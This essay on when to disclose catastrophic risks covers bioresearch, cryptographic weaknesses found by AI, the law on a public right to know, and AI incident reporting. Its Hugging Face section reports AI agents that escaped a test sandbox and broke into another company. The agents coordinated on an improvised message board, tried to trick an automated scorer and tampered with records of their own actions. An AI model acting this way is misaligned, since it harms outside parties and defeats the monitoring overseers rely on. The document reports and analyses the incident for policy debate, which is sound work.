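The deadline exists because a company that faces no publicity may never fix the flaw. In October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and the developers released a fix before they told the public, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired works only if someone can fix it fairly quickly. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that a hostile group finds the same flaw independently. The chance that this happens during a three-month repair is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. Over a two-year repair, the chance is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, and most users don't know during that time that they are exposed.

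### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. The experiments suggested that it might one day spread more easily among them.

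An American advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the papers after they had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the conclusions, so that the public would know about the danger and its consequences, but leaving out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

Flu researchers argued that laboratories monitoring bird flu needed the details to recognise a dangerous strain. Restricting access would have meant choosing which scientists could see them and stopping those scientists from passing them on. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 found no practical way to do this and favoured publishing in full after a delay. Fouchier had also already described the results at a conference in September 2011. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12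 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

Delaying publication couldn't allow time for a fix, because human immunity can't be patched in 90 days as software can. The delay did give governments time to write new rules for such research, and flu researchers paused their experiments for about a year. But the board had to decide after the work was finished. By then, its only choices were a full paper that might help an attacker and a redacted one, with no way to get the missing details to the right readers.

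### A warning about bacteria that do not exist

Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make them. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance, and few natural predators could limit their spread. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away.

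Some of the scientists who warned the public about mirror cells, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had once hoped to build one. Before going public, the group discussed the danger privately with immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists. They wrote that they had at first doubted the risk was serious. Their conclusion is more credible because several of them were arguing against their own research plans. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with their article so that other scientists could look for errors.

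One objection to going public was that the warning could give somebody the idea of making a mirror cell. The scientists reasonably answered that this would take years of work by highly skilled, well-funded people. At the time, the people most likely to make one were well-meaning researchers, and a secret warning wouldn't have reached most of them. If the work becomes much easier, the decision to go public will look less wise.

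Other scientists thought the group was worrying too early. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who works on mirror-image molecules, argued that mirror organisms were still a long way off and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. Single mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

In 2025 researchers met in Paris and Manchester and spent much of the discussion on which steps towards mirror life to restrict. This is partly an information hazard, since a precise list of forbidden steps would also be a rough guide to making it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included mirror life in its Doomsday Clock statement in January 2026 and observed that countries still had no plan for dealing with it. The warning has persuaded some of the researchers who might have done the work not to, but as far as the public record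 shows, no international agreement forbids anyone else from trying.

The mirror group could speak openly because it was ten years early. The flu board had a finished method on its desk.

### Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies face this problem when their own product is the hazard. In April 2026 Anthropic warned officials that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It kept the model off general sale and instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Microsoft, Google, Apple and others were founding partners, and the programme later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO. Participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

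Anthropic disclosed the danger and described its consequences, but restricted access to the model. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that it gave defenders a tool for finding flaws rather than a report of one. Someone still had to confirm and repair each of the 10,000 flaws and persuade users to install the repair. Organisations outside the programme could benefit from repairs to software that they and the partners both used, but they couldn't search their own systems with the model.

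A head start like this lasts only until someone else has a similar model. By September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, a model it said had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. It planned to limit the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Both companies chose voluntarily to restrict access, and a less careful developer might not do the same.

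### Weaknesses in the mathematics of the internet

Websites, banks and messaging apps rely on cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that should take far too long to solve. When an AI model finds a faster way to solve one of these problems, the right way to disclose the method depends on who uses the cryptographic system based on that problem.

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that no production system was affected. Publishing the attack therefore exposed nobody. HAWK's designers withdrew it from an American standards competition the next day.

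Anthropic's next results took longer to appear. They concerned lattices, the mathematics behind much post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The company sent drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published on 30 November. Rumours spread during those two weeks. On 26 November *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. The cryptocurrency founder Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew about the paper from a briefing, posted its title in scrambled form, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. The blog post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* gives the dates.

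The attack turned out to need a quantum computer and vastly more computation than known attacks. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026).

A one-line notice that the lattice work put no deployed system at risk would have revealed no method, so leaving it out seems hard to justify. But Anthropic also knew of other, undisclosed weaknesses that did affect systems in use, and people could easily have thought the notice covered those too. Also, if a company always announces when a finding is harmless, people will learn to take its silence as bad news.

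Those other weaknesses became public two days later, on 2 December, when the NSA, America's codebreaking and communications security agency, and two other federal bodies said in a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no system and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". This wording does not rule out a narrow threat, such as a rich government attacking a few valuable targets. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

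On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The post-quantum standards were not affected.

Coordinated disclosure works badly in this case because no single organisation maintains the internet's cryptography. Thousands of organisations have to replace it separately. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing the cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, even after bringing the date forward by years. Some of the harm may also be irreversible, since someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago could read them once a practical attack exists.

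Advice on how to fix a weakness can also help an attacker find it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used standard. An attacker could infer from these changes which methods might be weak. This is probably a weak clue, though, because organisations already had to replace much of this cryptography before quantum computers could break it.

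### The NSA's request and Goldwasser's reply

The NSA also reportedly asked the companies to pause their work on cryptography, or to leave it to small teams that coordinate with the agency. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

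Reports differ on whether the companies complied. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the joint statement to mean the companies were still running tests. Reuters reported a day later that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). The statement defends such research but does not specify whether it is continuing, so it is consistent with both accounts.

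The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, particularly when people need time to respond. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because cryptography is strong as a result of decades of open attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

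Her argument is strongest if foreign laboratories are close behind. A pause would then delay them very little, and defenders would lose the chance to learn which systems are weak. Her argument is weaker if the main danger is theft, because nobody can steal a discovery that a company hasn't made. So whether to pause depends on how far behind the rivals are and how well the companies guard their results, and outsiders have little evidence on either.

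### Who can judge the secrecy?

Twenty-one cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in late November to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. They serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers, so readers didn't have to rely on the company's account. The assessment doesn't cover the weaknesses the companies are withholding.

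For those, the public has the word of the companies and of two governments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to base security decisions on "whisper networks". The NSA has a conflict of interest as a judge, because it also collects foreign intelligence and can benefit from flaws that stay unrepaired. In this case it has pressed people to repair them quickly, which counts in its favour. But it is reportedly considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. If those rules covered outside reviewers, independent cryptographers without clearance could not check its decisions.

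Outsiders can sometimes test a claim without learning the method. For example, they could give the company a cryptographic lock and ask for the key. Matthew Green, a member of CIRG, writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to verify, while a subtle speed-up often needs human experts to check it. If VandeHei is right, the withheld attacks would still take enormous computing power, so a demonstration may be too expensive. In that case, trusted experts would have to read the work in confidence and report on whether the secrecy was justified, as the Lords committee did with Britain's classified risk assessment.

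CIRG has also asked the companies to report their models' failed attacks, including which systems resisted and how extensively the models attacked them. This would help people choose which systems to switch to. But if a company listed every widely used system that had resisted attack, an attacker would look first at the ones missing from the list.

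## Do people have a right to know about a remote danger?

People whose bank accounts rely on the weakened cryptography had no say in the decision to withhold details of the attack. Most would probably agree with the decision, because publishing the attack could help someone use it against them. That justifies keeping the method secret, but officials need another reason to hide the danger itself from people who might want to object to it or prepare for it.

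### Telling everyone who is at risk

On one view, a government owes the truth to anyone who faces a grave risk, even if the probability is small. People who don't know that a nearby laboratory handles deadly viruses can't agree to live with the danger, object to it or move away. Doctors have to tell patients about serious complications before an operation, and supporters of this view think governments owe citizens the same respect. The truth can matter even if nobody can prevent the disaster, because people may make different decisions about having children or saving for old age.

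The philosopher Sissela Bok supports this view with reservations in her book *Secrets*. Kirkus Reviews quotes her as writing that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice", and that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse". Bok therefore rejects any single test for when secrecy is acceptable. She defends people's control over secrets about their own lives, but is more suspicious of government secrets, because officials also have power over the people they keep uninformed.

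One objection to the comparison with medicine is that citizens can't refuse a national risk the way a patient can refuse an operation, and if everyone had a veto, nobody could build a dam. Supporters can reply that people consent to shared risks through parliaments, courts and public debate, all of which need information. Consent matters less for an asteroid, which nobody imposes, but people can still object to what their government is doing about it.

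### Telling the public by a fixed date

Staged notification is a compromise in which people who can verify or reduce the danger hear first, and everyone else hears by a date that officials can't move. The delay gives specialists time to catch mistakes and authorities time to secure supplies, and the fixed date keeps the secret from becoming permanent. NASA's notification procedure for asteroids follows this order but sets no deadline for telling the public.

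In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) suggested a condition that would make such delays more democratic. He argues that a government may keep something secret only if it has justified the secrecy in public. The condition responds to a dilemma: some policies that citizens would support can't work if everyone knows about them, but citizens can't hold officials to account for what they can't see. For example, a parliament could openly pass a law letting officials withhold news of a new danger for up to 60 days on certain grounds. Citizens wouldn't know which dangers officials were currently withholding, but they could debate the rule.

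The harm from delaying a warning depends on when the disaster could happen. If it has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens during a 60-day delay is about 0.16% (1% × 60/365). If an immediate warning would save 10,000 lives in a disaster during those 60 days, the delay leads to about 16 more deaths on average. If the disaster can only happen in 2050, the same delay does almost no harm.

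People who hear early may sell their houses or shares before their neighbours know. Officials can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by recording who knows and forbidding them to trade on the news. Officials may also keep finding reasons to extend the deadline for telling the public, so someone outside the department, such as a judge, should decide on extensions.

### Waiting while the evidence is weak

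The case for restraint is that news of a danger can distress millions of people without helping any of them. This is most likely if the evidence is weak, since the danger may soon disappear, or if nobody can do anything about it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, developed the theory behind this argument. In *Ruining Popcorn?* (2019), he points out that information can make people's lives better, make them worse, or have no effect. A calorie label on cinema popcorn may help one customer eat less and merely spoil the snack for another. In *Too Much Information* (2020), he argues that governments should decide what to disclose by its effect on human well-being, not by a general "right to know".

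C, the cost of telling, can include distress. In the earlier example, telling the public cost $20 million and could avoid $4 billion of losses, so it was worthwhile above a probability of 0.5%. Suppose the news reaches 60 million people, who would each pay $1 on average to avoid the worry. C then rises to $80 million, and the threshold rises to 2%. If nobody can act on the news, the benefit is zero and telling the public isn't worthwhile at any probability.

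This calculation is hard to use because officials can't ask people what they would pay to avoid a particular piece of news without telling them the news. Sunstein was also writing mostly about information like food labels and medical tests, where the person who receives it usually decides alone what to do.

A more basic objection is that officials may be wrong to think nothing can be done, and outsiders can't suggest a remedy for a danger they haven't heard of. Supporters of restraint can reply that officials should first consult specialists in private. Private consultation is reasonable for a few weeks, but without a deadline it could go on for decades.

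### Two disasters that officials had been warned about

European human rights law gives some support to a right to know. The European Court of Human Rights set out the duty to inform the public in *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a rubbish tip in the Istanbul district of Ümraniye. Slums had grown up around the tip, some within 50 metres of it. On 7 May 1991 experts reported to a local court that the tip had no system for collecting methane and that the gas could explode. The city council and three district councils received the report that month. The city council and two of the district councils tried to have it set aside, and the city council also opposed a request to close the tip temporarily.

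On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and the waste buried about ten homes and killed 39 people. Nine of them were relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız, who brought the case. A Turkish court gave two mayors suspended fines worth about €10 each.

The Turkish government argued that it had no duty to take preventive measures unless the danger was immediate. The judges replied that the danger had existed long before the experts described it, and that officials "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk". They found that Turkey had violated the right to life. The government couldn't show that it had given residents any information to help them assess the risk. The judges added that informing residents would not have been enough, because officials could have installed a gas-extraction system at reasonable cost.

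*Case of Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) applied similar principles to a natural hazard. Mudslides threatened Tyrnauz, in the Caucasus, almost every year, and in August 1999 one badly damaged the dam that protected the town. A state research agency, the Mountain Institute, asked several times for observation posts that could warn residents of the next mudslide. In March 2000 the head of the district warned the regional prime minister of possible "record losses". The regional government did not set up the posts or fund repairs.

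A mudslide hit a Russian town late on 18 July 2000. Residents went home the next morning, and at 1 p.m. a stronger one destroyed part of a block of flats. Officially, eight people died. The government said it had ordered an evacuation, but residents said they had never heard of the order, and the government couldn't explain how it had publicised it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the right to life, and described informing the public about the risks as one of the "essential practical measures" for protecting people.

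The judges also limited this duty. States have more freedom in dealing with natural hazards than with dangerous activities that people control, and courts must not impose an impossible burden on states. The duty to protect people from a natural hazard applies when the hazard is imminent and clearly identifiable, especially if it recurs in the same place.

### The Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention (1998) is a treaty on the public's rights in environmental matters, including the right to information, and applies mostly in Europe and Central Asia. It requires public authorities to warn people "immediately and without delay" if three conditions hold:

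- There is an imminent threat to human health or the environment, whether people or nature caused it.
- The authority has information that could help the public to prevent or reduce the harm.
- The threat may affect the people concerned.

The treaty doesn't define "imminent". *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects the committee's main interpretations of the treaty from 2004 to 2025. None of those listed under this article explains the word, so the committee has probably not yet had to decide what it means.

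People have a broader right to ask for information. Under the Aarhus Convention, anyone can request environmental information from a public authority without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to answer. It can refuse if disclosure would harm international relations, defence or public security, or if the document is unfinished. But it must interpret these exceptions narrowly, consider the public interest in disclosure, and release whatever it can separate from the secret parts.

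### Would these duties cover a 1% risk decades away?

The duty to issue a warning almost certainly wouldn't cover an asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2050, because the threat isn't imminent in any ordinary sense. The right to request information probably would, since an impact would affect the land and air, but people can't ask for a document unless they suspect it exists.

A danger that could strike on any day may count as immediate, even if it is unlikely in a given year. In the Istanbul case, the judges called the risk immediate although almost two years passed between the experts' report and the explosion at the rubbish tip. They seem to have meant that the tip could already have exploded at any time. They didn't set a minimum probability, so a 1% annual chance that a dam will fail might also count as immediate, particularly if the state built the dam.

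Other cases suggest that the danger doesn't always have to be imminent. In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), the same court found that Italy had breached residents' right to private and family life by not giving them essential information about a chemical factory near the town of Manfredonia. The residents needed the information to assess the risks of staying there, including the risk of an accident, and didn't have to show that an accident was about to happen. In 2024 the court found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, and ruled that governments must publish information important to their climate policies.

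Neither case involved a purely remote danger, because the Italian factory was also polluting the air and climate change is already happening. People who live near a known hazard that the state runs or licenses therefore have a much stronger legal right to information than a whole population that faces a small chance of disaster decades from now. Whether governments should tell that population about the danger is still mostly an ethical question.

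### Do people want to know?

If most people would rather not hear about a remote danger, the case for restraint is stronger. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), tested the demand for bad news with representative surveys of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. Interviewers visited people at home and asked whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions about their own lives. The German results for the five unpleasant questions were:

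| "Would you want to know today…" | Answered no |
|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| from what cause your partner will die? | 90.4% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| from what cause you will die? | 87.3% |
| whether your marriage will end in divorce? (imagining they were newly married) | 86.5% |

Only 1% of participants wanted to know the answer to all ten questions, which included pleasant ones such as what they would get for Christmas.

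Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero call this "deliberate ignorance" and explain it by regret. They suggest that people imagine how each possible answer would change their lives and try to avoid the one they would regret most. In their example, a 50-year-old might expect to lose 50 points of life satisfaction from learning of an early death and gain only 20 from learning of a late one, and so prefer not to know.

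The same theory leads to a different conclusion if people can act on the news. Suppose, using invented figures, that hearing of a real danger causes someone 50 points of distress but lets them take precautions worth 60, and that hearing the danger has been ruled out is worth 20. They gain 10 points in the first case and 20 in the second, so they should want to know. Private misfortune may therefore be a poor guide to a shared danger that governments could prevent, because people can vote for a mission to deflect an asteroid but not to postpone their own deaths.

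The surveys also differ from a public warning in that they offered certain knowledge of a personal loss, whereas a warning might give a 1% chance of a disaster for everyone. The researchers also chose questions because they seemed likely to make people prefer ignorance. In earlier studies of medical tests, only 10% to 30% of people typically refused to find out. Some of those tests were for Huntington's disease, which has no cure, so people may want bad news even when they can't prevent the outcome.

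The distress may also be smaller than people expect. In a trial published in 2009, Robert Green and colleagues randomly assigned 162 adult children of Alzheimer's patients to be told or not told whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. Over the next year, those who were told were on average no more anxious or depressed than the others. But all the participants had volunteered, and people who did not want to know might have reacted worse. James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but asked not to learn whether he carried the variant.

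Watson made this decision for himself, whereas an official who withholds a warning makes it for everyone. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero exclude such cases from their definition of deliberate ignorance, so their results don't show that people want officials to decide for them. Officials could instead publish the details of a remote risk where anyone who wants them can look them up, without sending an alert to every phone. Newspapers would still report the most frightening risks, so some people would hear about them without wanting to.

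The theory also predicts that people want to know less as an event gets closer. If that holds for shared dangers, people will be most willing to hear about a catastrophe while it is still remote, long before the Aarhus duty to warn them applies.

### Can the public always act by voting?

Opponents of restraint often reply that the public is never helpless, because people can vote for a government that will deal with the danger. One vote almost never decides an election, and elections are rarely about a danger decades away. But voters can also organise, lobby their representatives and support spending on research, and a slow danger gives them time to do so. Still, "never helpless" is too strong, because no government can prevent certain natural disasters, and a small country may have no influence over a danger that begins abroad. In those cases, the argument for disclosure has to rest on people's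 interest in planning their own lives.

Defenders of secrecy also appeal to voting, arguing that an elected government has the authority to keep secrets and that voters who dislike this can replace it. Mokrosinska carefully defends the first claim in *State Secrecy and Democracy*, arguing that secrecy can be a legitimate use of democratic authority. The second claim is weaker because, as Rahul Sagar explains in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, elections can control a government only if voters or its rivals have the information to judge what it has done. If a warning is kept secret, voters can't punish ministers for ignoring it.

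Thompson's condition partly answers this, since voters can judge an openly adopted rule on secrecy even if they can't yet judge each use of it. But they have to learn how the rule was used before the officials who used it leave office. The Strath report on hydrogen bombs became public decades after the ministers who kept it secret had left politics.

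## Who is told what about catastrophic risk from AI?

Ministers can only disclose what they know, and a few private companies hold most of the evidence about catastrophic risk from advanced AI: the unreleased models, the test results and the records of what the models did. Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission, whereas an amateur with a telescope can check an asteroid's position.

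The companies also profit from the technology, so they have reason to understate its dangers, though they may sometimes gain from stressing them. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that the safety rules the leading companies now support would cost their smaller rivals proportionally more.

There is also no agreed way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI in line with human goals, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. Sanger and Volz point out in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that nobody can know whether that is right. Unlike the three asteroid centres, two AI researchers with the same test results could reach estimates that differ a hundredfold without either miscalculating.

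A finding about AI usually passes from the staff who run the tests to the company's leaders, then to any outside evaluators they invite, then to regulators and the public. It can stop at any of these points, so even the company's leaders may not hear of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give these dates:

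| Date (2026) | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace suspicious activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service, and OpenAI tells its developer about the flaw |
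| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI system has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

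OpenAI went public about a day after it made the connection, which is fast. Most of the delay came earlier, because the company didn't know what its agents had done. Some staff had seen the message board weeks before, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

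OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the evidence. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report working at OpenAI for a total of six days without payment from the company. They read or analysed more than a thousand complete records of what agents had done and reasoned, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

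OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes agents that were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues also disagreed with this account of the motive. They concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some had also tampered with records of their own actions. These findings matter for judging the danger because developers rely on automated checks and on those records to notice when a model misbehaves.

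OpenAI and the investigators agreed beforehand on a narrow scope for the investigation. According to Redwood Research, the investigation left out the events in training since May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI had investigated the incident, and what it planned to change. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, though the investigators stated that, apart from cuts they had noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff missed it.

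News of other incidents came out more slowly. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website for health statistics. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the Government", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public (Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).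 OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that California was singling it out for something every major AI company had found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

### What the law makes companies disclose

Three American states have passed similar laws for companies that train the largest models: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws place the most extensive duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU has its own rules in the AI Act.

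| Rules | What regulators receive | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical incidents within 15 days; summaries of the risks from models in internal use, normally every three months | The company's safety framework; a summary of risk assessments when it releases a model; anonymised incident figures in a yearly report to lawmakers, from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same, with the yearly report from 2028 |
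| Illinois, from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same as New York, plus a redacted copy of a yearly independent audit | The same, plus a summary of the audit and the redacted copy, with the yearly report by January 2029 |
| EU, since August 2025 | Notice of the largest models within two weeks; serious incidents "without undue delay" | A list of those models; summaries of safety documents in some cases |

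In all three states, a company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The states define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition sets a level of harm but no probability, so each company has to decide whether a 0.5% chance is "material".

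The legal definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower than it sounds. Three of the four kinds require that someone has died or been hurt, or that a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The fourth requires that a model used "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring out such deception. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth could apply. The state could point out that agents had evaded controls and altered records, but OpenAI could reply that they were trying to fool a scorer rather than the company. The law may therefore not cover a near miss, even one that is a good warning of something worse.

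The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when a company discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the company learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this part of the New York law a marked departure from California's. Staff found the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software on 5 July. If it had counted as an incident and both laws had applied, New York's deadline would have been 8 July, three days before agents got into Hugging Face. California's would have been 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

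The public can't read most of what companies report to the states, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws. The California Legislature reasoned that releasing them might threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. This is a good reason while a flaw is unfixed, but a weaker one once it is fixed. None of the three laws sets a date for making the reports public.

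Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. This partly meets Dennis Thompson's condition that people should be able to debate the reasons for secrecy in public.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The company chooses and pays them, but may not have a financial interest in them or make payment depend on the result. They check whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but don't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Regulators are entitled only to the redacted report, so an auditor may know more than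 the state. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a national standard in practice because they are so alike (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

In Europe, a company must notify the European Commission when a model's training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Companies that follow the code send the Commission detailed safety reports but publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

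The laws now set a minimum for what AI companies must tell outsiders and officials, so the complaint in Branch (2026), *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, that companies largely decide this for themselves is no longer quite true. But companies still write their own frameworks, judge which risks are material, and are usually the only ones who can tell that an incident has happened.

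### What governments test and publish

Britain's 2023 National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic risk. It briefly described AI's benefits and dangers, but gave no worst-case scenario or probability like those for pandemics and floods. The chronic risks analysis of July 2025 also treats AI as a long-term pressure that can make other dangers worse. This was reasonable for a technology that was changing gradually, but an AI incident can unfold within days, as the three-day break-in at Hugging Face did. Neither document describes what a severe AI incident might look like for local emergency planners.

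The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models, often before release and with the companies' agreement. It has published results for some named models and trends across many others, but it withholds details that could help someone misuse a model. The public therefore learns what some models can do from testers who don't sell them. However, the institute relies on companies for early access, which may make it reluctant to publish something they object to.

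The International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts, gives ministers and the public the same text. It explains where specialists agree and disagree, without reducing their views to a single probability of catastrophe. Because it relies mainly on published research, it can't supply the information that companies withhold.

Some government testing of AI models is classified. Since 2024 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has tested how much Anthropic's models know about building them. Anthropic has announced the tests and a filter that the two organisations built to detect dangerous questions. The detailed results are secret, as they should be, because a list of the correct answers would help someone build a bomb. An overall judgement, such as whether a model gives significant help beyond what is in a library, would be safer to publish, though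 a hostile government could use even this to decide which model to steal.

In the summer of 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets companies submit new models to the federal government for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz describe it as voluntary and full of loopholes. It doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Officials heard early about Claude Mythos Preview only because Anthropic chose to warn them.

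### The dismissals at OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from employees, who may disagree with their employer about how much to share. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

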